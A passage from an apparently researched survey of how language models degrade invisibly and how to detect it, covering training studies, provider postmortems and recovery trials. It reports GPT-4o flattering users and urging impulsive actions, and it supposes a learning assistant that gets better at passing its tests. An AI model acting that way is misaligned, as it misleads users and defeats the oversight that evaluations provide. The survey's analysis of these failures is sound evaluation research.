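Small changes to the training setup affected whether models kept writing traces. Llama-R1-8B stopped producing traces for chemistry when the training examples left out the trace markers, but still produced them in 71 per cent of responses when the examples contained an empty trace. Excluding the empty trace from the training loss, so that the model was not rewarded for writing nothing, preserved many more traces in three of the four models. These measures help prevent models from losing their traces during fine-tuning, but the experiments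 did not test whether a model that has already stopped writing traces can be made to start again.

### Two routes to the same setting

Path dependence is another way for an evaluator to be misled, because two models can finish training under the same settings and still differ. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for it in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers of which people prefer one. DPO compares the model with a fixed reference copy and measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer y₊ and away from the rejected answer y₋:

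m = log [π(y₊) / π_ref(y₊)] − log [π(y₋) / π_ref(y₋)]

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer and π_ref is the probability that the reference copy gives it. The loss for the pair is

L = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−βm))],

so training makes m larger. The number β, which the developer chooses, determines how large m must become before the training pressure fades. The fraction in the loss reaches about 0.95 when βm = 3, which requires m = 300 if β is 0.01 but only 150 if β is 0.02.

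Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, either directly at β = 0.01 for 200 steps or at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200. The logic score was the average difference between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers, so a positive score means that the model favours the right ones. Over five random seeds, the score averaged +0.29 for the direct route and −0.12 for the indirect route.

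A paired t-test gave p = 0.032, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which makes weaker assumptions about the data, gave p = 0.0625. All five seeds changed in the same direction, which gives the lowest two-sided p-value possible in this test with five pairs (2 of the 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns, or 0.0625). The test therefore could not have passed the 0.05 threshold however large the effect was.

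The design is a more serious weakness than the statistics. The logic score came from only three questions. In one run at β = 0.01, their scores were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so the average was slightly above zero even though the model preferred the wrong answer on two of the three. The indirect route also involved twice as much training. There was no comparison run of 400 steps at β = 0.01, so the extra steps could explain the whole difference.

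Pollanen interprets a higher β as stronger pressure towards the preferred answers and concludes that such pressure leaves lasting damage. In the original derivation of DPO, however, a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference copy, and the figures of 300 and 150 above are consistent with this. Pollanen's explanation is therefore doubtful, even if the difference between the routes is real. The claim that the loss is irreversible is also weak, because the only repair tried was the final 200 steps of DPO.

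Behavioural evaluation did detect this decline, since the logic questions test the model's outputs. A developer could still miss it by relying on the training settings or on the margin m that DPO optimises. When Pollanen trained Llama-2-7B at 13 values of β, higher margins went with lower logic scores (correlation −0.91). A developer who chose the version with the highest margin would probably have ended up with one of the worst at these three questions.

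### Longer pre-training, worse fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) that more pre-training, the initial training on a vast body of text, can improve a model but make its fine-tuned version worse. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, from different points in pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. They tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs.

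Springer and colleagues compared two checkpoints of a language model, one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did better before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it did up to 3 per cent worse than the other on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2 per cent worse on standard tests such as science questions. Its results had fallen to the level of a model pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this "catastrophic overtraining", a strong term for a drop of 2 or 3 per cent. They did not see it in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

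To find the cause, they trained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. With noise, perplexity improved at first and then got worse as training continued, although it kept improving without noise. When more noise was added, perplexity began to worsen earlier in training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Even with the best learning rate for the new task, perplexity on web text eventually worsened for four of the six tasks.

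They explain this mathematically with a network of two linear layers, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s removes a squared error of s². But each layer multiplies the noise in the other, and learning a feature increases the weights that do the multiplying. The feature therefore also adds an error of cs, where c depends on the size of the noise and the width of the network. The net change in the noisy network's error is

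cs − s² = s(c − s).

Under noise, learning a feature helps only if its strength, s, is greater than c. The figures below are invented, with c = 1 and features of strength 4, 2 and 0.5. They leave out a constant error that the noise adds at every stage.

| Features learned | Error without noise | Error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.50 |

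The third feature makes the untouched network perfect but the noisy one slightly worse. An evaluator who tested only the untouched network would see steady progress.

Another group has reproduced the decline. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on two instruction datasets and again found that ordinary fine-tuning gave worse results for later checkpoints. They then replaced the sudden switch between datasets with a gradual one:

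J = (1 − α) J_pre-training + α J_fine-tuning,

where J is the loss being minimised and α rises steadily from 0 to 1 early in fine-tuning. With this change, later checkpoints did as well as earlier ones or better, and the best result on one dataset came from the very last checkpoint. The longest-trained model was therefore fragile under one recipe and sound under another. A developer can use the gentler recipe only with access to suitable pre-training data, which someone who has downloaded a model may not have.

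The cause is still in dispute. OLMo-1B's checkpoints come from a single run in which the learning rate fell as the token count rose, so either could be responsible. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) examined two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pre-training and then dropped. The models' sensitivity to weight noise stayed flat during the constant phase and jumped when the rate fell. The researchers also fine-tuned checkpoints from one of the models, SmolLM3, and the loss of general ability increased at the same point. They say they cannot claim causality.

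Token count still seems to matter. Springer and colleagues trained small models with a learning rate that fell to zero in every run, yet sensitivity grew with the number of tokens. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models trained on up to 192 billion tokens, though the two teams share several members. Even these experiments don't fully separate the explanations, because longer runs of this kind also spend more steps at low learning rates.

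None of these studies found a test of the unmodified model's outputs that revealed its fragility. The noise test reveals it without fine-tuning, using only the weights and some text, but it is not a behavioural evaluation because it changes the weights before scoring the outputs. Ordinary benchmarks detect the decline after fine-tuning, but a developer might then blame the fine-tuning data.

### Models with nearly equal losses

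Comparing checkpoints from different points in training leaves open whether models with the same loss can respond differently to fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights move slightly. If fine-tuning moves a model's weights a distance d in a direction where the loss has curvature κ, the original loss rises by roughly

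½ κd².

The formula predicts that doubling the curvature about doubles the forgetting for the same movement in the weights. In small models, it usually overestimated the damage but gave a rough upper limit. Among models with equal pre-training loss, those trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) forgot less.

They then continued training an existing model with a billion weights, once with the standard method and once with SAM. The standard version had an average benchmark score of 43.2 and the SAM version 42.9. Despite its slightly lower score, the SAM version was the better choice for further work. After both versions had learned a set of mathematics problems equally well, it had lost 31 per cent less of its general ability. It also lost 40 per cent less when they stored the weights at four-bit precision.

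Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, can create a similar conflict. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that for one model with a billion weights, the usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest pre-training loss, while 0.3 gave the best average result after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets. For the largest model, with 4 billion weights, a single value was best on both measures, so the conflict doesn't always arise.

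The largest comparison of models with similar losses is Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026). They trained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. The models differed only in random starting weights and data order, and their final losses fell within a 5 per cent band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The cities in each fine-tuning question were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On test questions that mixed the two groups, the models' best accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent.

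Pre-training loss predicted these results poorly. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.41, which accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation. Two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that did best after fine-tuning, about as many as would be expected by chance. Testing the fine-tuned models on new questions of the kind they had trained on would not have helped much either, since the typical model got 89 per cent of those right. Changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than changing the pre-training seed, except for models in the middle of the range.

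The researchers also tried to transfer a good model's ability to two poor ones. Training the poor models to copy its outputs raised their agreement with it on the most likely next token from 81 per cent to between 83 and 84 per cent, but their accuracy on mixed questions after fine-tuning stayed at 7 per cent. Training them to copy its internal activations, both before and during fine-tuning, raised that accuracy to 28 per cent in one model and 27 per cent in the other. Copying activations from deep layers also helped in Pythia-160M, a language model trained on ordinary text.

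Models can therefore become more alike in their outputs without becoming more alike in how they learn. But the outputs in this experiment still differed on about one prediction in six, so a better output test might have told the models apart. None of the 278 models had declined from a better state; the poor ones were poor from the start, by chance. The experiment also covered only one artificial task.

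### Networks that stop learning new tasks

A network trained on many tasks in turn can lose plasticity until it can hardly learn the next one. Dohare and colleagues (2024) reported that as this happens, some units die, the weights grow, and the activations vary in fewer independent directions. A dead ReLU unit receives a negative total input for every example, so it always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights leave its output at zero, so gradient descent on those weights cannot revive it.

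Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, propose a mechanism for this. As a network learns one task, its final layer comes to fit that task's labels closely. When the labels change, correcting the old answers tends to lower the total input to many units. After enough task changes, many units' inputs are so low that their outputs barely respond to changes in input, and learning slows.

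In one test, networks had to memorise random labels for 1,200 images, then new random labels for the same images in each later task. Networks built from ELU units, a smoother relative of ReLU, scored 10.1 per cent over tasks 31 to 50, about the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten labels. Limiting the growth of the weights raised this to 86.0 per cent, but the same limit slightly lowered accuracy with real labels.

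A second experiment changed how a network learned without changing its current predictions. Suppose a ReLU unit has a total input z = 2. Its output is 2, and its slope is 1, so the output follows any small change in z. Nakatsuka and Kubo altered such units so that the output stayed the same but the slope came from another point in the network's training. If the unit's total input at that other point was −3, the altered output is

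ReLU(2) + ReLU(z − 5) − ReLU(−3).

At z = 2 this still equals 2 (2 + 0 − 0), but the slope is now zero. At the moment of the change, the altered network had the same weights, activations, predictions and loss as the unaltered one. In three settings, giving a degraded network its early slopes raised accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 points, and giving an early network degraded slopes lowered it by 6 to 68 points. In every comparison, accuracy changed in the same direction for all ten seeds.

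These pairs reproduce the two-weight example in working networks, but they are artificial because the experimenters changed the units' activation functions, which ordinary training does not do.

Counting dead units cannot reliably replace training a copy on a new task. A unit can lose its slope on most examples but still respond to a few, which slows learning even though the unit does not count as dead. Nakatsuka and Kubo cite earlier work that found loss of plasticity without any dead units. Their mechanism applies mainly to simple networks that lack normalisation layers, which keep activations within a steady range. The remedies that worked in a transformer and a small language model acted on components shared by all the tasks, which the mechanism does not cover.

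The experiments may also exaggerate the problem by switching tasks abruptly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) changed each task gradually into the next. With random labels, for example, they moved the training targets gradually from the old label to an even spread over all labels, and then to the new label. Across four sets of tasks, including two with text, networks kept their plasticity much longer when the change was gradual. Patil and colleagues found something similar on sequences of 100 image tasks. Blending in the previous task's loss at the start of each new task improved both training and test accuracy, but continuing the blend throughout each task made the results worse.

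Some lost plasticity is repairable. In many networks with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant has little or no effect on the outputs, but it does change how far each training step moves the network relative to its size. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, call this relative step size the effective learning rate. For plain gradient descent it is

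η / ‖θ‖²,

where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate drops to a quarter. By holding the weights at a fixed size and raising the learning rate again, Lyle and colleagues got networks to revise their internal features and generalise better, both in image classification with a growing dataset and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

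Raising the learning rate could harm a language model that has become fragile. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned language models to the same training loss at different learning rates, those trained at higher rates lost more general ability. A developer may therefore need to raise the rate for a network that has stopped learning and lower it for one that forgets too easily, but can't tell from an unchanged benchmark score which problem the model has.

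## Observations of degraded systems in use

The quality of a commercial AI service depends on the model's weights, the serving software and, in many systems, state that accumulates during use, such as conversation history, saved memories or a queue of unfinished work. The serving software sends each request to a machine, runs the model there and picks words using the model's probabilities. Problems with the weights, software or state can look the same to users, who get worse answers, but the remedies differ. Engineers can correct software and reload weights from a saved copy, while accumulated state often has no clean copy to restore.

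Most of what outsiders know about such declines comes from reports that the providers chose to publish, usually after users had complained.

### Faults in the serving software

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains that three overlapping software faults had caused Claude, the company's family of language models, to give some users poor answers for weeks.

| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Known reach | What ended it |
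|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August to 4 September, with the fix reaching all of Anthropic's own services by 16 September | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing |
| Wildly unsuitable words sometimes got a high probability, such as Thai words in an English reply | 25 August to 2 September | Three models; no share published | Return to the earlier configuration |
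| The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Late August to 12 September | One model for certain, two more possibly; no share published | Return to the earlier code, then a more exact method |

The last of these began with an attempted repair. Claude's probabilities are spread over many chips, and some calculations ran at higher numerical precision than others, so the most likely word could differ between chips. Engineers had added a workaround for this in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a worse bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. That bug appeared only with certain models and batch sizes, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

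Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations and released them to small groups first. It says the evaluations missed the problem partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The early fault would probably have been hard to detect. Even if every request sent to the wrong server had failed, a true accuracy of 80 per cent would have fallen only to 79.4 per cent, well within the margin of error of a 1,000-question test, which is about 2.5 points either way. In the worst hour, accuracy could have fallen to 67 per cent. Such a test would easily have detected that drop, but only if someone had run it on the live servers at the time. Anthropic has since said that it will run evaluations continuously on its live servers.

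An average over all requests also hides how uneven the harm was. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. User complaints eventually led engineers to the faults. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody connected them with a routine change that day in how the company distributed requests among its servers.

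Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces further problems with Claude Code in 2026 to three changes in the product around the model. One of these, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. Anthropic's evaluations had shown a slight loss of quality, which it accepted, but it reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. Another, on 16 April, added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of testing had found no decline. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

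The remaining fault, from 26 March to 10 April, damaged the state of running sessions. Anthropic wanted to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude had no record of why it had made its earlier choices and became forgetful and repetitive. A benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session cannot detect a fault that appears only after an hour of idleness. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff were also using different versions of the product from those its customers used.

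A different behavioural measure did detect a change in Claude Code. InfoQ describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code first. The audit used only records of the model's behaviour, but examined how the model worked as well as what it produced. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all of the audit's claims.

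When users of OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, reported a steady decline, its engineers investigated and found no single large fault. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) attributes the decline to several smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour. New features had encouraged some of those shifts. One such feature, compaction, replaces a long session's history with a shorter version.

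### Changes that came from training

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was in the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers rate a model's responses during training and adjust the weights to make highly rated ones more likely. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

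The usual tests gave good results, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. The user trial partly measured what the training had just encouraged, because OpenAI's trials also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not say what share of users were affected, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week.

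A more trivial habit lasted much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Unlike many faults, this one did not show up as a falling evaluation score. While training the model to offer a "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had accidentally given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. Its responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. A feedback loop in training nevertheless spread the habit to other modes.

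OpenAI knew about the increase in goblin mentions after GPT-5.1 but, as Gizmodo reports, investigated again only after they rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It then withdrew the personality and removed the faulty reward. The habit still appeared in early tests of GPT-5.5, and Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) quotes an observer who found a line about it in Codex's standing instructions. Such an instruction can suppress a habit without removing it from the weights.

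An older case shows the opposite mistake, in which a collapsing score suggests a loss that may not have happened. In March 2023, researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and it was right 97.6 per cent of the time. In June it was right only 2.4 per cent of the time. All the numbers were prime, so giving the same answer every time would have scored either 100 per cent or zero. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor suggests that fine-tuning had changed the model's default answer and that the model may never have been good at recognising primes. This is an outsider's guess, but including some non-prime numbers would have shown whether it was right.

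### How often failures go unnoticed

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, tries to count failures that an operator's measurements miss. Bajaj calls a failure evaluation-blind if every measurement the operator takes is within its normal range while the system is failing. The blindness is incidental if some available measurement would have detected the failure, and structural if none could. The sycophancy of GPT-4o was an incidental case, because OpenAI could have tested for it. The two-weight models with identical outputs are a structural case for any test that leaves the weights fixed.

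Bajaj collected 50 incidents, of which 36 came from public sources such as court documents, regulators' filings, company reports and the press. The other 14 were composites based on anonymised business cases. Bajaj classed 19 of the 36 real incidents (53 per cent) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and someone found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

| Kind of failure | Real incidents | Silent |
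|---|---|---|
| Safety and legal compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Connection between the model and other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |

The 53 per cent figure applies only to this collection, not to AI systems generally. Public records omit failures that nobody discovered, which makes silent failures look rarer than they are. They also rarely include failures that set off an alarm and were quickly fixed, which makes silent failures look more common than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Bajaj also treats evaluation failures as silent by definition, and without them the figure is 14 of 31, or 45 per cent.

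Most of the incidents do not involve a model getting worse. In one, a lawyer filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Another, the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, involved conventional accounting software. Only the four incidents in the last row concern a change in a model's behaviour, far too few for a meaningful percentage. A second expert labelled 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on the kind of failure in all of them, but did not check whether the failures were silent.

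Pandey's study, which Bajaj cites, is more relevant to hidden decline. In one case from an AI agent system, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of outputs fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level.

### Has any public case shown irrecoverable weights?

None of the providers' reports describes a failed attempt to repair a model's weights. Anthropic fixed its faults by correcting software and instructions. OpenAI ended the GPT-4o episode by restoring an earlier version of the model, and it does not report trying to repair the version it withdrew.

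A lack of reported cases is weak evidence that irrecoverable models are rare. A company with a good checkpoint has little reason to spend money finding out whether a bad one can be repaired, or to publicise a model that went wrong before release. Degradation that nobody notices also goes unreported.

Faulty training code could leave hidden damage in the weights. Bajaj describes an error in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. Under one setting, the library miscalculated part of the weight updates. Training loss still fell normally, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification. The number of affected training runs is unknown. Bajaj does not compare models trained with and without the error, so it is unclear whether it made any model noticeably worse.

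### Systems that keep learning or remembering

The providers' faults arose in models whose weights stayed fixed between releases. If a system keeps learning from its users, its pre-release score may no longer apply. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the example is a hypothetical programming assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to refuse less often, although nobody has attacked it. Constant testing might not solve the problem, because the assistant could also learn from the tests and become better at passing them.

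That example is hypothetical, and the post, from January 2026, notes that learning of this kind had not reached the most advanced models at scale. But a system can change its behaviour without changing its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, include systems that adapt to the current conversation or save information for later ones, both of which are already in wide use. They write z for the system's internal state, which covers its weights, memories and earlier exchanges, and x for a question. After turn t of session s, the system draws its answer from the distribution

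p(· | zₛ,ₜ, x).

A test before release samples answers from p(· | z₀,₀, x), where z₀,₀ is the starting state. Its results apply to what users will get only to the extent that later states behave like z₀,₀.

Testing every user's copy after every update would be impractical. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting copies of a system through long simulated histories before release, pausing the learning at intervals to test them. They would use the results to train a monitor to forecast how a user's copy will develop.

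Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge two plausible obstacles to forecasting, but say that only experiments can establish how serious they are for a given system. First, if tiny differences between copies grow quickly, forecasts will soon fail. A difference that doubled with each session, for example, would be about a million times larger after 20 sessions. Second, a system might be able to settle into several stable patterns of behaviour. Even if every simulated history ended in a good pattern, a rare sequence of inputs could still lead to a bad one.

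Rolling back a system that learns in use discards whatever it has learned since the restored version was saved, as it does for a model fine-tuned over many rounds. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatic controls that pause or reverse learning as soon as its course becomes hard to predict. These would limit the loss if monitoring detected the problem early enough.

Stored memories seem easier to repair than weights. An operator can delete a harmful document, but according to the Oxford post, nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. However, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it, and that an agent's lasting state also includes permissions, passwords and unfinished commitments. They surveyed 435 works and describe rollback as the rarest capability for managing such state.

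Public reports from users suggest that the available tools often restore only part of what was lost. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) examined 128 reports of people using recovery features in AI agents and similar systems. The run recovered fully in 19 cases and partly in 54, recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in the other ten. Rollback or undo led to full recovery in one of 15 reports. One user undid an agent's bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it, and another found that the command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helpers. Logs worked better, with seven full recoveries and no failures in 25 reports, because they let people work out what had gone wrong and repair it themselves.

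Hapuarachchi warns against reading these figures as failure rates. The only evidence for 98 of the 128 reports is entries in public bug trackers, which people mostly write when something breaks. The study covers recovery of tasks and files, not of model weights.

### An overloaded system that stayed collapsed

A running system can also stay in a bad state after the cause has gone. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (van Rooyen, 2026) demonstrated this with a program that handled a queue of tasks with deadlines. If a task missed its deadline, the program released its result unchecked, which created more work, as an AI agent's unchecked mistake might.

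Let ℓ be the rate at which new tasks arrive from outside, as a share of what the system can handle, and x the total load including the extra work. Each late task creates α new ones on average, and the deadline is θ times the average time a task takes. In a simplified model, the share of tasks that are late is e^(−θ(1−x)), so

x = ℓ + αx e^(−θ(1−x)).

When the outside load ℓ is 0.6, with the experiment's settings of α = 0.5 and θ = 8, x is about 0.61 in the healthy state. Fewer than 5 per cent of tasks are late, and they add little work. But if a temporary surge makes every task late, every two tasks create a third. The total load is then 0.6 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.2 times what the system can handle, even after the outside load returns to 0.6, so the queue keeps growing and every task stays late.

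In the experiment, van Rooyen gradually raised the outside load and then lowered it. Over eight runs, the system collapsed at loads between 0.69 and 0.80. As the load fell, the system recovered only near 0.16, after clearing a backlog that had reached about 18,000 tasks. The recovery point was probably this low because of how fast the load came down. In the model, the backlog shrinks at any outside load below 0.5, so a slower reduction should have allowed recovery at a higher load. If each late task creates at least one more (α ≥ 1), reducing the outside load is never enough, and the operator has to stop the extra tasks or clear the queue.

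The computing times, deadlines and delays were real, but the program solved systems of linear equations and contained no AI model. Van Rooyen also built in the rule that late tasks create new ones, so the experiment doesn't show that AI services behave this way. The experiment used a single worker, whereas commercial services use many. In all eight simulated runs with 16 workers sharing the load, the healthy state lasted the whole observation period, more than ten times as long as it typically lasted with four workers or fewer. Engineers have documented similar collapses in large conventional computer systems, for example when programs keep resending failed requests and so prolong the overload. Van Rooyen leaves measuring α in working AI agents to future research.

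Overload of this kind does not damage the weights. Clearing the queue can get the service running again, but it discards the waiting tasks and does not reverse actions that people or programs have already taken on unchecked results. A benchmark run on a separate copy of the model would give the same score whether the service was healthy or collapsed, but response times on the live service would show the problem immediately.

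## Studies of tests that might tell the cases apart

An overloaded service responds slowly, but damaged weights may have no visible effect, even on the usual benchmark score. Researchers have tried three additions to ordinary scoring. In a recovery trial, they repair copies of a model and measure how far the copies recover. For an internal measurement, they compute a quantity from the weights or activations. In repeated monitoring, they run the same check at intervals and raise an alarm when the result leaves its normal range.

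| | Recovery trial | Internal measurement | Repeated monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Procedure** | Fine-tune copies under fixed rules, then test them | Run fixed inputs through the model and summarise its activations or gradients | Repeat a test and compare each result with a healthy baseline |
| **What it can detect** | Whether the chosen repairs work | Some differences that outputs don't show | A decline in whatever the test covers |
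| **Cost** | High, because it takes many training runs | Seconds per check on a small model | Low per check, but it never ends |
| **Access** | Weights or a fine-tuning service, and repair data | Weights, and usually a healthy version for comparison | Often outputs alone |
| **Known errors** | Mistaking slow recovery for none, or fresh learning for recovery | Looking for change in the wrong direction; cut-offs that fail on other models | False alarms, late alarms and blind spots in the test |

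### How to run a recovery trial

An evaluator who chooses the repairs, the budget and the pass mark after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict. A sound trial goes as follows:

1. Copy the damaged model and a healthy reference, such as an earlier checkpoint, and leave the originals alone.
2. Write down the permitted repairs, the budget, the test, the success level and the required probability of success.
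3. Choose repair data that do not contain the answers to the test.
4. Apply each repair to the damaged copies, and apply the same repair to healthy copies as a control.
5. Repeat every run with several random seeds.
6. Compare the repaired models with the success level and with the repaired controls, and give a margin of error.

The control, a healthy model given the same repair, matters because the repair itself can do harm. Suppose a healthy model scores 77 per cent and a damaged one 57, and the same fine-tuning raises the damaged model to 60 but lowers the healthy one to 65. Without the control, the 17 points between 60 and 77 would look like lasting damage. In fact most of that gap comes from the fine-tuning, and the two models differ by only five points after it. The attempts to repair language models trained on junk posts had no such control.

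A single score can also hide what a repair did. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) describes trials in which the experimenters damaged models with 70 to 500 million weights themselves, so they knew exactly what the damage was. They separately scored how well the models performed the task, how far the weights returned towards their original values, and how well other behaviour was preserved. One final test used names that were not in the repair items, and another asked about the same names in different wording.

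### How many failures are enough?

If a repair works with probability p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n failures and no successes, the highest value of p that the evidence still allows, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a repair fails in all ten trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^0.1 = 0.26, so it might still work about a quarter of the time.

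| Trials, all failures | Highest recovery probability still allowed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Many experiments use three seeds. For example, with one unlearning method, Yong and colleagues' image classifiers did not relearn a forgotten class in any of three runs. On its own, that result is consistent with a true recovery rate of up to 63 per cent (the one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit).

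Showing that a repair is reliable also takes many runs. To establish a success rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, an evaluator needs 29 successes in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is the first power of 0.9 below 0.05. If one repair takes 200 hours of computing, 59 trials take 11,800 hours, before any control runs, and each further repair on the list needs its own set of trials. Running more seeds cannot make up for a poor choice of repair, because 59 failures at a badly chosen learning rate show only that this learning rate doesn't work.

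### Collapse as failed recovery

The January 2026 preprint *Entropy Collapse*, which counts a model as collapsed when a fixed set of interventions fails, follows part of this procedure. It requires the experimenter to choose the interventions and the observation period beforehand and to repeat each trial, typically 10 to 100 times. This is a real improvement on calling a model collapsed because its outputs vary little, since the same may be true of a model that has merely specialised.

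The preprint's demonstration is much weaker than its definition. The figure that introduces the method uses synthetic data. The preprint does not identify a model in its language-model example, and according to its data statement, the study generated no original datasets. The numbers are best read as an illustration of the method.

The preprint counts any change in entropy above 0.05 as recovery, even a decrease. Between rounds 15 and 25 of the example, entropy fell from about 3.1 to 2.0, or 0.11 per round, so the rule would count the model as recovering throughout its steepest decline. A better rule would require variety to rise to a stated level and stay there. A healthy control would also have helped, because a stable healthy model might hardly change after the intervention and so fail the same test.

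The preprint reports that varying the tolerance for failed recovery between 0.10 and 0.30 shifted the point at which collapse was declared by at most a few rounds. This is hard to reconcile with the only recovery rate it gives, 0.15, which lies inside that range.

### Telling slow recovery from none

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) ran more convincing trials in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. They removed whole layers, which makes a model smaller and faster, from four language models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, and then fine-tuned what was left. After the cut, each model's score in school mathematics was at most 7 per cent of the intact model's.

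Each model received 1 million tokens of repair data, spread evenly over six kinds of task. A later, longer repair used 4.48 million tokens. Both repairs used three seeds.

| Model | Mathematics retained after 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21% | 29% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 15% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 21% | 37% |

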